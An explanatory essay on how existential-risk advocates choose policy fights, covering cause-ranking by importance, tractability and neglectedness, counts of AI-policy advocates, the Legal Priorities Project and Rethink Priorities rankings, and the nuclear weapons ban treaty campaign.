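# Choosing which policy fights to pursue in existential-risk advocacy

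## What existential-risk advocacy is and what choosing a fight involves

Existential-risk advocacy tries to persuade governments and companies to make decisions that reduce the chance of a permanent global catastrophe. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of some other permanent destruction of humanity's long-term potential. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the concept in 2002, and his paper *Existential Risk* (2013) defines it slightly more broadly, to cover all intelligent life originating on Earth. Both definitions require the loss to be permanent, so a war that killed a billion people would not be an existential catastrophe if the survivors could rebuild. Bliss's *Existential Advocacy* (2024) points out that American law uses a narrower definition, since the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 defines existential risk by human extinction alone.

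In *The Precipice Revisited*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord discusses climate change, nuclear weapons, pandemics and artificial intelligence (AI) as four of the biggest sources of existential risk. His 2020 book, *The Precipice*, put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at 1 in 6. Bliss reports his estimates by source as 1 in 10 for AI that does not share human aims, 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics, 1 in 30 for human-made dangers that nobody has yet foreseen, and 1 in 1,000 each for nuclear war and climate change.

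Other writers in the field disagree sharply. William MacAskill, also an Oxford philosopher, suggested in 2022 that the total risk is probably below one percent. In a caveat quoted in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, Ord asked readers to rely on his numbers only for the right order of magnitude. Bliss warns that such estimates could be wrong by several orders of magnitude in either direction. Errors that large could reverse the ranking of AI and nuclear war, which are only two orders of magnitude apart on Ord's list. The advocates Bliss studied still treat AI as the leading threat, and most of the available evidence about the field concerns AI.

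### Advocacy, research and the forms advocacy takes

Advocacy here means work intended to change what governments or companies decide, as distinct from research on what they should decide. Dickens makes a similar distinction in a review of the AI-safety field commissioned by the research organisation Rethink Priorities: policy research works out which policies are good, and policy advocacy tries to get them implemented. People often do both. A researcher who briefs a senator's staff is advocating during the briefing, and a lawyer who turns a paper's proposal into the text of a bill is doing some of each. The distinction still matters when a group chooses its work, because an advocate has to ask somebody for something, while a research paper can leave open who should act.

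The most direct way to ask is to meet an official. Samuel Buteau, working alone in Canada for the campaign group ControlAI, brought together members of Parliament from several parties who signed a public statement on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, a 2026 essay by the head of the French AI-safety think tank CeSIA, also credits him with setting off a series of parliamentary hearings. The case shows how much access one person can get, although the essay is a sympathetic source and hearings are some distance from a law.

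Advocates also draft legal text to bring to meetings with officials. Legislators' offices seldom have time to turn a general idea into legal text, so an advocate who arrives with a clause has a better chance of getting it into a bill. Dickens gives the example of model clauses that require AI developers to test for dangerous capabilities before release. Public campaigns put pressure on officials through voters, the press and allied organisations. The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons persuaded hundreds of organisations to make one demand, a ban on nuclear weapons, and won a Nobel Peace Prize for its work.

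In litigation, advocates take the demand to a judge. Bliss describes lawyers considering suits to stop an AI company from releasing a risky product, and cites climate cases as the nearest models. Those cases have had mixed results. In 2021 Germany's Constitutional Court struck down a national climate law, citing a special duty of care towards future generations. In 2020 an American federal appeals court threw out the claims of 21 young plaintiffs in *Juliana v. United States*, ruling that the courts could not give them a remedy.

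Advocates spend money on elections to change who makes policy decisions. Built In's *These Super PACs Are Plotting an AI Regulation Showdown in 2026* reports that the AI developer Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First, a pro-regulation nonprofit whose opponents include the group Leading the Future. Many organisations mix methods. According to the Washington Examiner's *Red-state AI regulation push has links to the Left*, two groups that want AI safety laws, Encode AI and the Secure AI Project, combine political donations, lobbying and public campaigns in Republican-led states, and in Nebraska they hired lobbyists within days of each other.

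### From a cause to a tactic

A fight is a contest over one identifiable decision, with a decision-maker, a demand and usually opponents. "Working on pandemics" is too general to count as one. To get from a general worry to a fight, a group has to choose at several levels, which are easy to see in the example of synthetic DNA manufacture.

The cause is engineered pandemics, which are outbreaks of a disease that somebody has deliberately made more contagious or more deadly. Within that cause, a group picks an issue, such as the rules for laboratory experiments that make viruses more transmissible, or the stockpiling of protective equipment. Suppose it picks synthetic DNA. Customers can send a commercial supplier a sequence of genetic letters and receive the DNA in the post, so somebody who wanted to assemble a dangerous virus might order its parts.

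Next, the campaign chooses its ask, the specific thing it wants a decision-maker to do. Here it might be a law requiring every supplier to screen orders before shipping, by comparing each sequence with those of known dangerous organisms and checking who the customer is. Smaller asks include a government requirement that covers only suppliers selling to publicly funded laboratories, or a request that suppliers screen voluntarily.

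The target is the person or body with the power to grant the ask. The choice of ask and the choice of target constrain each other. In the United States, a duty on every supplier would probably need an act of Congress, so the targets would be legislators, starting with those on the committee that handles the bill. A condition on research grants might need only the approval of the agency that pays them. A group with good contacts in the agency and none in Congress may reasonably prefer the smaller ask for that reason alone.

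The last choice is the tactic, which is how the group tries to influence the target. The group might brief committee staff, offer them a draft, or recruit suppliers that already screen and would like their competitors to bear the same cost. A street protest would be poorly suited to changing the wording of a grant condition, but it might make more sense for a popular bill that had stalled because party leaders would not give it a vote.

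The case of synthetic DNA suggests that expert agreement about an issue is not enough to change policy. According to *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, specialists have for years recommended screening synthetic DNA, and the American government's AI Action Plan mentions it, yet in mid-2026 it was still not mandatory. If no target the group can reach is able to grant its ask, the group has to go back and choose another ask, and sometimes another issue.

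### How many advocates there are

The available counts cover AI and are rough. The most widely used comes from Jason Green-Lowe, who ran an advocacy group called the Center for AI Policy. Dickens and the CeSIA essay both rely on it. In 2025 Green-Lowe used organisations' websites and LinkedIn profiles to sort staff by job title, and divided managers and support staff between research and advocacy in proportion to their organisations' work. He counted a little over 200 full-time researchers on AI governance in the United States and about 56 full-time advocates, or about 3.6 researchers per advocate. He left out technical safety researchers, government employees and the ten people at his own organisation.

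Readers have reason to be careful with the ratio, because Green-Lowe did not publish his list, so outsiders cannot check how he sorted it, and because he was arguing at the time that the field should move people from research into advocacy. He did test the objection that researchers also talk to officials. The ratio would still be about three to one if every researcher spent a tenth of the working week on advocacy and did it half as well as a professional.

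Stephen McAleese counted more widely in 2025. Using web searches and an AI research tool, he listed 45 organisations worldwide that do non-technical AI safety work, and estimated from their websites that they had about 500 full-time staff in total. The common statement that 500 people work in AI safety governance comes from this estimate. Far fewer are advocates. The total includes about 50 people at the European AI Office and 25 at Britain's AI Security Institute, who are government staff and more likely to be lobbied than to lobby others. The organisations McAleese labelled as advocacy groups have about 80 staff in total. The CeSIA essay still used both counts in the summer of 2026, and there does not seem to be a newer one. If the field has grown since, the figures are too low, but advocates would still be scarce unless the true numbers were many times higher.

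Industry has many more people. Tanglis and O'Grady (2026), in *Generative Influence*, a report for the consumer group Public Citizen, searched federal lobbying disclosures and found that 3,570 lobbyists worked on AI issues in 2025, up from 1,332 in 2022. That was 26 percent of all federal lobbyists. When they counted each lobbyist once for every client, corporations and their trade groups accounted for 82 percent of the total. But they included anyone whose filing mentioned AI, data centres or self-driving vehicles even once, such as the American Hospital Association's 28 lobbyists, and these people work on many other subjects. The 3,570 lobbyists therefore shouldn't all be counted as opponents of the 56 advocates.

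Advocates are also at a disadvantage in money and access. Bloomberg Government's *The Web of Tech Power Fighting to Shape the Future of AI* (2026) put AI lobbying in 2025 at a record $130 million. Senior European Commission officials held 97 meetings on AI in 2023, 84 with industry and 12 with civil society, according to figures from the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory that the CeSIA essay repeats. By Dickens's quick estimate, work to get policies adopted receives less than a tenth of what research receives within AI safety.

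If five people spend a year on one bill, about nine percent of the American advocates in Green-Lowe's count are unavailable for other work that year.

### What is unusual about the field

Most interest groups answer to someone. A trade union that fights for the wrong clause, for example, will hear complaints from its members. But the people with the most at stake in existential risk are mainly people who do not exist yet, and one of the 53 people Bliss interviewed pointed out that they cannot weigh in. Future generations have some legal standing on paper, since 81 national constitutions refer to them, but they cannot tell an advocate that she has picked the wrong bill. Bliss found that the lawyers and other legal advocates in this field try to make up for this with formal procedures for choosing goals and strategies, partly to guard against their own biases. These procedures may not be an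 adequate substitute for a constituency, but they at least require advocates to write down their reasons.

The catastrophe also has no precedent. Aviation regulators learned from crashes, but Bostrom argued in 2002 that nobody can handle existential risks by trial and error, because the first error may leave nobody to learn from it. Campaigners therefore lack a past disaster to point to, which would be their most persuasive evidence. Success is also hard to recognize, because if a campaign prevents an extinction, the following year looks like any other. Advocates have to judge themselves by nearer events, such as a vote or a change in a company's practice, which may not affect the risk.

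Officials also have limited time. One of Bliss's interviewees said that lawmakers respond to the subject by asking how they can think about it with "so many crocodiles closer to the boat". The crocodiles are things like prices, crime and the next election, and voters expect officials to attend to them first. Even specialists in AI policy mostly write about more immediate problems. The CeSIA essay reports a search of 1,534 written submissions to a United Nations consultation on how to govern AI, in which 518 contained the word "cyber", 32 discussed biological risks, and one mentioned "takeover". Counting exact words is a crude measure, but a reader of the essay who searched more loosely still found that only about seven percent raised something like loss of control over AI.

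Another difficulty is that a catastrophe that begins in one country would not stay there, so an advocate who wins everything she wants from one legislature may have removed only part of the danger. Climate campaigners also face this problem and that of absent future people, but they can point to floods and heatwaves that have already happened.

### What American groups may do

In the United States, a group's legal form determines some of its choices. A charity, or 501(c)(3), can do research and public education. It can also lobby within limits, and most charities can elect a spending test that limits even the largest to $1 million of lobbying a year. It cannot support or oppose candidates. Charities are the easiest form to fund because donors can deduct their gifts from tax. An advocacy nonprofit, or 501(c)(4), can do unlimited lobbying that serves its purpose and can take part in elections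 if that is not its primary activity. Its donors get no deduction but can usually stay anonymous, as they can at Public First. A super PAC can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, but it cannot give money to candidates or coordinate its spending with them. It must disclose its donors, who may include nonprofits that do not disclose theirs.

Campaigns often set up two or three of these bodies together. A group that has only a charity cannot spend any money to defeat a hostile senator. A group that relies on foundation grants will find it hard to pay for much lobbying, because private foundations face heavy taxes on money they earmark for it.

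Within those limits, a group with a handful of staff has to rank the issues, usually by their importance, their tractability and how neglected they are, and then check that winning the fight it has in mind would actually reduce the risk. It also has to roughly estimate whether advocacy can change the decision at all. Then it has to decide when to act, how much to ask for, and whether to put everyone on one fight or spread them over several. The group should also write down its theory of change, the steps by which it expects its work to lead to the result, and test it against what happens. Few groups manage this in order, because a bill can appear with a hearing three weeks away and force them to answer many of these questions at once.

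## Ranking issues by importance, tractability and neglectedness

Groups in this field that rank issues formally tend to use a method from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out from evidence how a given amount of money or time can do the most good. The standard version is in 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*. 80,000 Hours is a charity that gives careers advice, and it wanted to know how much good one more unit of resources would do, whether the unit is a dollar or a year of somebody's work. That is hard to estimate in one step, so the charity split it into three parts:

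- Importance = good done ÷ percentage of the problem solved
- Tractability = percentage of the problem solved ÷ percentage increase in resources
- Neglectedness = percentage increase in resources ÷ extra dollar

Multiplying importance, tractability and neglectedness cancels out "percentage of the problem solved" and "percentage increase in resources", leaving good done per extra dollar. In an invented example, solving one percent of a problem saves 1,000 lives, each one percent increase in resources solves 0.2 percent of it, and the field spends $10 million a year. An extra $1 million is then a ten percent increase and saves 1,000 × 0.2 × 10 = 2,000 lives. If the field already spent $100 million a year, the same $1 million would be a one percent increase and would save 200 lives.

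The three definitions only work together. In ordinary speech, a problem is tractable if an extra dollar achieves a lot, but that already depends partly on how much other people are spending. Someone who scores tractability in this everyday sense and then adds points for neglectedness counts the same advantage twice.

Neglectedness belongs in the formula because of diminishing returns. People tend to do the cheapest and most promising work first, so latecomers to a crowded field find less left to do. *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty* (Owen Cotton-Barratt, 2014) reached a similar formula by modelling research on such problems. If a problem might take $10 million or $10 billion to solve, we can reasonably assume that each doubling of spending has about the same chance of being enough. A field that has spent $10 million then gets as much from its next $10 million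 as a field that has spent $1 billion gets from its next $1 billion. An extra dollar is therefore worth about a hundred times more in the smaller field, provided the two problems are equally important and tractable.

In *The law of logarithmic returns*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) expected the results of a field with many unrelated problems to grow with the logarithm of its resources, and he found support in data on drug approvals and past research. If progress equals *k* × ln(*R*), where *R* is the resources spent so far, the next dollar adds *k*/*R*. Here *k* is tractability and 1/*R* is neglectedness.

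In 2016, 80,000 Hours published a full calculation that scored ten causes on a scale where every two points meant a factor of ten, according to Effective Altruism Concepts' *80,000 Hours focus area recommendations*. Risks from AI came first and, on the charity's baseline assumptions, were more than a thousand times as promising as health in developing countries, which came last. The essay *Effective Altruism*, on the blog Thing of Things, points out that few people attempt this calculation. Most seem to use importance, tractability and neglectedness as headings for a discussion instead.

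### From an issue to a single fight

The formula needs some changes before an advocate can use it on a fight. A bill passes or it does not, so "percentage of the problem solved" has no obvious meaning. Importance becomes the reduction in risk if the campaign wins. Tractability and neglectedness, multiplied together, become the rise in the chance of winning that each dollar buys:

Value per dollar = risk reduction if won × rise in the chance of winning per dollar

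Merging the two terms loses little. *Evaluation Frameworks*, an essay on the limits of the method, describes the three factors as a proxy for the marginal impact of an effort, and with one bill and a known set of legislators, a group may be able to estimate that impact more directly. The rise in the chance of winning must be counterfactual. Cotton-Barratt recommends comparing what would happen with and without the extra investment, so a group that joins a campaign already certain to win adds nothing, however good the law. The short formula also assumes that a lost campaign has no effect, which is often untrue, since a defeat may educate legislators or put them off.

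The table applies the formula to three fights, each costing $1 million. All the figures are invented. The audit law would require outside experts to inspect AI developers' safety work.

| Fight | Risk reduction if won (percentage points) | Rise in the chance of winning (percentage points) | Expected risk reduction (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA screening law | 0.05 | 10 | 0.005 |
| AI audit law | 0.2 | 3 | 0.006 |
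| Treaty halting AI development | 3 | 0.1 | 0.003 |

The audit law ranks first and the treaty last, although the treaty would do fifteen times as much good if it came into force. If $1 million raised the chance of a treaty by 0.3 percentage points instead of 0.1, the treaty's result would triple to 0.009 and it would rank first. The two estimates differ by only two chances in a thousand, and no advocate has a record of the thousands of similar campaigns needed to show which is right. The ranking therefore depends on the least certain number in the table. The ten-point estimate for DNA screening is also a guess, but a group could at least compare it with what happened to similar bills.

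The figures for risk reduction are no more reliable. A three-point cut is plausible only if the danger from AI is large, as in Ord's estimate of 1 in 10. Someone who accepted Ord's figure for engineered pandemics but put the risk from AI at 1 in 100 would probably divide both AI results by ten, and DNA screening would then lead by a factor of about eight.

The exercise is still useful, but a group should draw only limited conclusions from it. The table's gap of a fifth between the top two fights is too small to mean anything, so the group might as well choose the one where it has better contacts. It can drop a fight that comes out a hundred times worse than the others on every plausible set of figures. For gaps between these extremes, the most useful step is to find which estimate could reverse the order and how far it would have to move, then spend some time refining that estimate before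 hiring anyone.

### How the Legal Priorities Project chose its goals

Bliss has written the only detailed outside account of a group working this way. He studied the Legal Priorities Project, a nonprofit founded in 2020 by students and a visiting professor at Harvard Law School. When he studied it, it was the only legal organisation in the world devoted to existential risk. He observed 59 of its online meetings over five months in 2021 and 2022, read its internal documents, and interviewed 53 people there and at other organisations. After the fieldwork he kept attending meetings and began contributing to the group's strategic discussions. He says he broadly shares its concern about existential risk and that his good relations with its members probably influence some of his interpretations. Outsiders also cannot check the internal documents or the anonymous interviews, so his account is stronger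 evidence of how the group reasoned than of the quality of that reasoning.

Most lawyers who work for social change start with a cause they already care about, but the people Bliss studied tried to choose one by reasoning from moral first principles. They discussed these principles often in broadly utilitarian terms, though some called themselves only "2/3 utilitarian". They then used importance, neglect and tractability to judge where they could do the most good by those principles. This approach is unusual among public-interest lawyers. Bliss cites research by the legal scholar Deborah Rhode, who found that only 14 percent of public-interest law organisations used extensive formal processes to make decisions.

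When the study began, the group was focusing on engineered pandemics. These could kill enormous numbers of people, governments were paying them little attention, and there was some evidence that lawsuits could help stop unsafe laboratory practices. The group thought AI was also highly important and neglected, but less tractable. It later shifted its attention to AI because new opportunities for legal and political action had appeared. Bliss says such changes came out of long discussions, including a three-day retreat he attended, and he reports no numerical scores.

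After the chatbot ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, AI attracted far more political interest, which gave advocates more openings but also brought other people into the field. This account, in which only tractability changed, is therefore a little too simple. An issue that becomes easier to win often becomes less neglected for the same reason, and a group that revises only its estimate of tractability will exaggerate what its own work adds. The move may still have been right, because the benefit of more officials willing to listen can easily outweigh the drawback of a few more people talking to them.

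The group compared both small and large decisions with doing nothing. When the United Nations was preparing a declaration on future generations, the staff debated at length whether to send formal comments. They asked whether their input would change anything and what else they could do with the same hours. An internal report advised weighing every legal action against the alternatives, including the chance that a legislature or government would take up the issue anyway. Some of the people Bliss interviewed believed that the $5,000 cost of an event could instead save a child from a preventable illness.

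These habits have drawbacks. Some participants told Bliss that too much attention to uncertainty could overcomplicate strategic discussions and cause too many changes of direction. One said that an organisation has to stay on a path for a while instead of changing it every few weeks. This matters especially in legislative work, because an advocate who leaves an issue also gives up the trust of the officials who handle it.

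### Dickens's ranking for Rethink Priorities

The Legal Priorities Project did most of its ranking in private, whereas Dickens published his reasoning. Rethink Priorities asked him in 2025 to survey AI safety and find neglected projects. He narrowed the task to two areas, advocacy about existential risk from AI and ways of making advanced AI go well for animals, and named four top ideas:

- talking to policymakers about existential risk from AI;
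- writing legislation to reduce it;
- persuading AI companies to train their models to take animals' welfare into account;
- developing and evaluating plans for protecting animals after AI has transformed society.

The four make up his top tier, in no particular order. Below them he listed honourable mentions, including protests, media work and a direct push for an international treaty, and then a long list of other projects.

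Dickens narrowed his options in large part by neglectedness. He set aside technical safety research because companies and philanthropists already fund it heavily, and he preferred policy advocacy to policy research because far fewer people do it. He knew of only seven organisations that had spoken to policymakers about existential risk from AI specifically, and some of them had at most one full-time person doing so. He also argued that research reduces risk only when governments or companies adopt its recommendations. This reason for favouring advocacy differs somewhat from the usual one, which is diminishing returns. If good proposals are going unused because nobody is promoting them, an extra advocate raises the value of research that others have already paid for.

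Dickens's case for working on animals nearly applies the formula. He supposed that an AI aligned with human wishes would have an 80 percent chance of being good for animals and a 20 percent chance of being bad for them. According to the report's summary, less than 5 percent of AI safety resources go to animals. If value per dollar falls in proportion to the money already spent, as he suggested it might, work on animals would be at least four times as cost-effective as AI safety work in general. But this assumes that a bad outcome for animals matters about as much as the disasters AI safety work is meant to prevent, and Dickens thought the animal problem was probably less important.

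He rejected some issues as intractable even though they scored highly on the other two criteria. He considered the welfare of digital minds (AI systems that might have experiences of their own) and several other problems extremely important and more neglected than the danger that AI will not share human aims. He left them out because he saw no way to solve them before AI becomes powerful enough to transform society. He thought there was a 25 to 75 percent chance of that happening within five years, so he favoured work that produces results quickly. The standard formula has no term for deadlines, so a group that expects one has to account for it when estimating tractability.

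Dickens cited public support and SB 1047 as evidence that regulation was achievable. SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of large AI models, passed the legislature before the governor vetoed it in 2024, and he reasoned that a near-win suggests a win is not far off. He thought both policy and technical research were unlikely to prevent extinction, but he was more hopeful about policy.

Dickens acknowledged that he had only three months and no background in policy, and that he spent an hour on some topics that could have filled a doctoral thesis. His comparison favoured briefing policymakers over holding protests, but he described it as a very rough calculation. A more important limit for anyone choosing a policy fight is that he ranked kinds of work and spent little time on which policies to promote, because he believed that many different policies would help. An organisation that followed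 his advice and hired someone to talk to legislators would still have to decide which policies to ask for.

### Where the method can go wrong

The essay *Against neglectedness* argues that 80,000 Hours gives too much weight to how few people are working on a problem. There are several reasons to share that worry in advocacy.

An issue may be neglected because it is hopeless. Professional lobbyists and experienced campaigners choose their fights with some care, so if all of them have avoided a bill, they may know that the committee chair will never let it through. But a fight on behalf of people who do not yet exist may be neglected simply because those people cannot hire lobbyists and nobody else has a reason to pay for it. To tell these cases apart, a group has to find out why others have left the issue alone, which former legislative staff can often explain.

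*Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* also argues that hopeless problems are rarer than they look. It considers someone who accepts that one cause is 300 times larger than another but would still give the smaller one about a third as many resources, because it might be 100 times more tractable. The essay responds that a hundredfold difference in tractability is a very strong claim. Under logarithmic returns, a problem that needs a hundred doublings of effort is only 100 times less tractable than one that needs a single doubling, and a hundred doublings would multiply the effort by about 10³⁰. To defend a gap that large, the sceptic must believe that the smaller cause is unusually easy, that returns are far from logarithmic, or that there is no feasible plan for attacking the larger cause.

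The last exception matters most for ambitious campaigns. Dickens wanted to include a treaty push among his top ideas, and it should have scored very well on neglectedness, since he knew of only one organisation, the Global AI Risks Initiative, that was directly pursuing one. He left it out because he saw little political will for a strong treaty in 2025 and because, as he put it, "I don't know how to do it". That seems the right way to treat a fight with no plan. Until somebody can describe the next few steps, a small probability in the table is only a guess, and the first money should go to looking for a plan.

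The assumption of diminishing returns can fail too. Cotton-Barratt's logarithmic law describes fields with many separate problems, whereas a campaign for one bill needs a certain number of votes and gets nothing for falling just short. Up to some threshold, each extra dollar may be worth more than the one before. Dickens mentions two examples, though he does not present them as a criticism of the formula. Policymakers are more likely to notice a risk if people bring it up repeatedly, and a voluntary pledge by AI scientists not to build dangerous systems would need roughly a majority of them to sign. In such cases neglectedness can mislead, because a newcomer may achieve more by joining a crowded campaign that is two votes short than by taking up one that nobody is working on.

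A third difficulty is how to count opponents' spending. When 80,000 Hours compares diseases, nearly all the money in a field goes toward solving the problem. In a political fight, some of the money goes toward blocking the solution, and Dickens judged that AI companies spend mostly against safety rules. Including their spending in the total makes AI regulation look crowded and therefore unattractive, even though most of that money is spent against it, while ignoring their spending makes the fight look less contested and easier than it is.

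A simple model from the economics of contests shows how much opposition can matter. Suppose that each side's chance of winning equals its share of all the money spent. A campaign with $1 million against opponents with $1 million has a 50 percent chance, and another $1 million would raise that to 67 percent. Against opponents with $50 million, the same addition would raise the chance from about 2 percent to about 4 percent. Someone who looked only at supporters' spending would call the two fights equally neglected, yet the extra $1 million adds roughly nine times as many percentage points in the first. In real legislatures, the chance of winning is not proportional to spending, and opponents may spend more once they see a campaign growing. Even so, the model shows why a group should estimate supporters' and opponents' efforts separately and treat only a shortage of supporters as neglect.

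Despite these problems, it is still worth asking how many others are working on an issue. The answer seems more useful for narrowing down causes, where fields are large and varied, than for choosing between particular bills. At that later stage, it is usually better to estimate directly how much one more group would change the chance of winning.

### Who sets the priorities

Better evidence cannot settle part of the formula, because how much good it does to solve a problem depends on whose interests count and by how much. Two of Dickens's four top ideas concern animals because he began from the premise that animal welfare matters, and a reader who rejects that premise would drop both. Similarly, people who give little weight to future generations will rank a danger by how many people alive today it might kill, which could put ordinary pandemics ahead of more speculative threats.

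There is a dispute over who makes these choices. In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp objected that a small, unrepresentative group with a particular moral outlook had too much influence over the study of dangers that affect everybody. Bliss cites their paper for a related complaint, that the existential-risk community is unwelcoming to certain counterarguments, including doubts about how it sets priorities and whether AI should come first. He also mentions the charge that the community has become a monoculture. If that is right, the formula makes the problem worse, because precise-looking numbers can make one group's values look like findings.

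The movement's demographics give the complaint some support. In a 2020 survey of effective altruists that Bliss cites, about 71 percent of respondents were men, about 76 percent identified as white only, and the median age was 27. The survey was not limited to existential-risk advocates, but Bliss also describes them as disproportionately white, male and elite-educated. He suggests that people with these advantages may be less aware of present suffering and so more inclined to focus on future populations. Some of his interviewees had seen the effect in international policy work, where diplomats from poorer countries resisted proposals on existential risk because they thought the subject drew attention away from their own people's problems and distrusted the rich countries where the ideas came from.

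Bliss disputes the charge of closed-mindedness, saying he saw the opposite. Organisations in the field offer prizes for the best criticism of their own conclusions, and members of the Legal Priorities Project often asked for a round of counterarguments in meetings. One participant said that anybody who proved AI was not a big risk "would be celebrated". Bliss thought the group questioned its assumptions far more than academics do. His first-hand account is useful evidence, although he was by then sympathetic to the group, which may not have been typical. It also answers only part of the complaint, because people who share values can argue vigorously about what follows from them without ever having to defend the values themselves.

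Some participants defended the narrowness more directly. One told Bliss that it might be "almost irresponsible" to follow the prevailing views of people alive today, because human beings are bad at recognising unlikely disasters and at caring about distant generations. Another argued that existing democracies are themselves exclusive, since they consider only the preferences of the living. Both points have some merit, but somebody still has to decide what future people would want, and participants admitted that this was difficult. They usually answered that future people would want their basic needs met and their options left open. That is a good reason to prevent extinction, but it helps little in choosing between an AI audit law and DNA screening.

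Most of the people Bliss interviewed accepted that the movement should be broader, and some were trying to broaden it. A Kenyan member of the Legal Priorities Project ran an eleven-week fellowship for about 60 law students in Nairobi. Some of the students at first found the focus on the distant future almost ridiculous when compared with poverty, hunger and corruption. He said that in a survey at the end, they rated people in the far future as the cause that deserved the most concern. The fellowship seems to have persuaded new people to adopt the movement's priorities, but it would have been stronger evidence against the critics if the students had also changed some of the organisers' priorities.

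The American civil rights movement set an awkward precedent. Bliss cites the legal scholar Derrick Bell, who argued that the movement's lawyers prioritized school integration while many of the Black families they represented cared more about teaching quality. Those families could at least object to their lawyers' priorities. The advocates Bliss studied have mostly resisted building a mass movement because they fear that group loyalty and strong emotions would weaken their habits of doubt and careful comparison. Bliss recommends including a wider range of people while keeping a core committed to the method, but leaves open how far the movement should expand.

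He mentions a proposal from the philosophers Tyler John and William MacAskill to set up panels of citizens with an explicit mandate to represent future generations. Few advocacy groups could organise one. It is easier to publish the values and guesses behind a ranking in a form that outsiders can alter. 80,000 Hours did this in 2016 with an online quiz that let readers change the assumptions and see which causes ranked highest.

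## Checking that a win would reduce the risk

The formula for the value of a fight begins with how much a win would reduce the risk, and advocates can easily overstate that figure. They tend to picture the law working as its drafters intended, whereas many laws cover the wrong people, go unenforced or disappear after an election. Four tests help to correct the estimate:

- Does the decision bind the actors who create the risk?
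- Will anybody enforce it?
- Can the dangerous activity move somewhere the decision does not reach?
- Will the decision last as long as the danger does?

The answers can go into a rough calculation. For example, a hypothetical rule would cut a risk by one percentage point if everyone in the world obeyed it. It binds companies responsible for half the risk, they do 60 percent of what it requires, and a third of the restricted work moves abroad. The cut is 1 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.67, or about 0.2 percentage points. If the rule survives for only half of the dangerous period, the cut falls to about 0.1. For some risks, even this estimate is too high. A terrorist may need only one careless supplier, so a rule that covers nine suppliers in ten could remove much less than nine-tenths of the risk.

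Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI-safety organisation, has guessed how much a complete win on AI might reduce the risk of an AI takeover. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* reports that he put the risk at about 45 percent if the world carries on roughly as it is, and at about 7 percent under a strong international agreement with real enforcement and a slowdown. He has since estimated a smaller reduction. He assumes an agreement that would pass most of the tests, so a group shouldn't credit a national reporting law with a large share of the reduction.

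### A ban that the nuclear powers refused to join

According to Swinburne University's *How Melbourne activists launched a campaign and won a Nobel prize* (2017), the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN) had decided by 2010 to pursue a treaty that countries without nuclear weapons could conclude whether or not the nuclear powers took part. The nuclear powers could then no longer block the campaign by refusing to participate, but any treaty ICAN won would probably bind only countries that had no nuclear weapons to give up.

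A grant from the Norwegian government helped pay for an office in Geneva. More than 150 campaigners met in Vienna in April 2012 and agreed to emphasise the harm nuclear weapons do to people, according to ICAN's own timeline. Norway, Mexico and Austria then hosted three conferences on the subject in 2013 and 2014. Campaigners brought survivors to speak. Just Security's *How We Persuaded 122 Countries to Ban Nuclear Weapons* says they also presented data on accidents and near misses that diplomats found hard to dismiss as irrelevant.

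They also asked governments for one manageable step at a time. Duck of Minerva's *ICAN's Road to the Nobel Peace Prize* says they lobbied states first to attend the conferences, then to sign a "humanitarian pledge", and later to vote for formal negotiations. By ICAN's account, 127 nations backed the pledge, a United Nations working group recommended negotiations in 2016, and the General Assembly approved them that December. On 7 July 2017, 122 states adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons.

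Each party to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons promises "never under any circumstances" to develop, test, produce, possess, stockpile or use nuclear weapons, or to threaten to use them (text reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026*, 2026). The treaty came into force on 22 January 2021, 90 days after the fiftieth state ratified it, as NTI's *Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons* explains.

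By the first review conference, in 2026, 75 countries were parties and another 26 had signed without ratifying, according to WPXI's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the meeting, and none has joined the treaty. Their allies that rely on nuclear weapons for protection haven't joined either. Norwegian People's Aid's *Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor 2026* (2026) counts 33 of these allies. Support is weakest in Europe, where the only parties are Austria, Ireland, Malta, San Marino and the Holy See.

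The *Ban Monitor* also compares the conduct of all 197 states with the treaty's prohibitions, whether or not they have joined. In 2025, 152 states already complied and 43 did not, all of them outside the treaty. The treaty's members therefore seem to have had little to change, so it clearly fails the first test. These findings carry some weight because the *Ban Monitor* supports the treaty and had ICAN staff among its contributors.

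Meanwhile, Norwegian People's Aid estimates that the number of warheads available for military use rose from 9,272 in 2017, when the treaty was adopted, to 9,745 at the start of 2026. The total including retired warheads is still falling slightly, but only because Russia and the United States are dismantling old ones. The numbers might have risen faster without the treaty, but rivalry between the major powers is a more obvious influence on them, and it is hard to see any effect of the treaty in the figures.

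Enforcement of the treaty has hardly come up. The parties postponed choosing an authority to verify that a nuclear power had disarmed, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons At A Glance*. They would need to choose one if a nuclear power applied to join, but verification would not help while every nuclear power stays out of the treaty.

### Whether stigma and finance make up for it

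ICAN's supporters reply that critics are judging the treaty by a goal it never had. World Politics Review's *The Nuclear Weapons Ban Treaty Is Already Working* argues that early participation by the nuclear states was never a condition of success. On this view, the treaty stigmatizes nuclear weapons, which starts arguments inside the countries that have them or depend on them, and those arguments may eventually lead to disarmament. Reveraert (2019) describes this as the treaty's main goal. According to the Nobel Prize's *International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons*, even the committee that gave ICAN its Peace Prize accepted that a ban would not by itself eliminate a single weapon.

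The argument has some historical support. ICAN's *The Nuclear Weapon Ban Treaty* cites treaties against other weapons that influenced states which had not joined them. The best-known example is the 1997 ban on anti-personnel landmines. But nuclear weapons matter far more to their owners' defence plans than landmines did, and stigma can fade when governments feel threatened. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland decided to leave the landmine treaty because of the danger from Russia.

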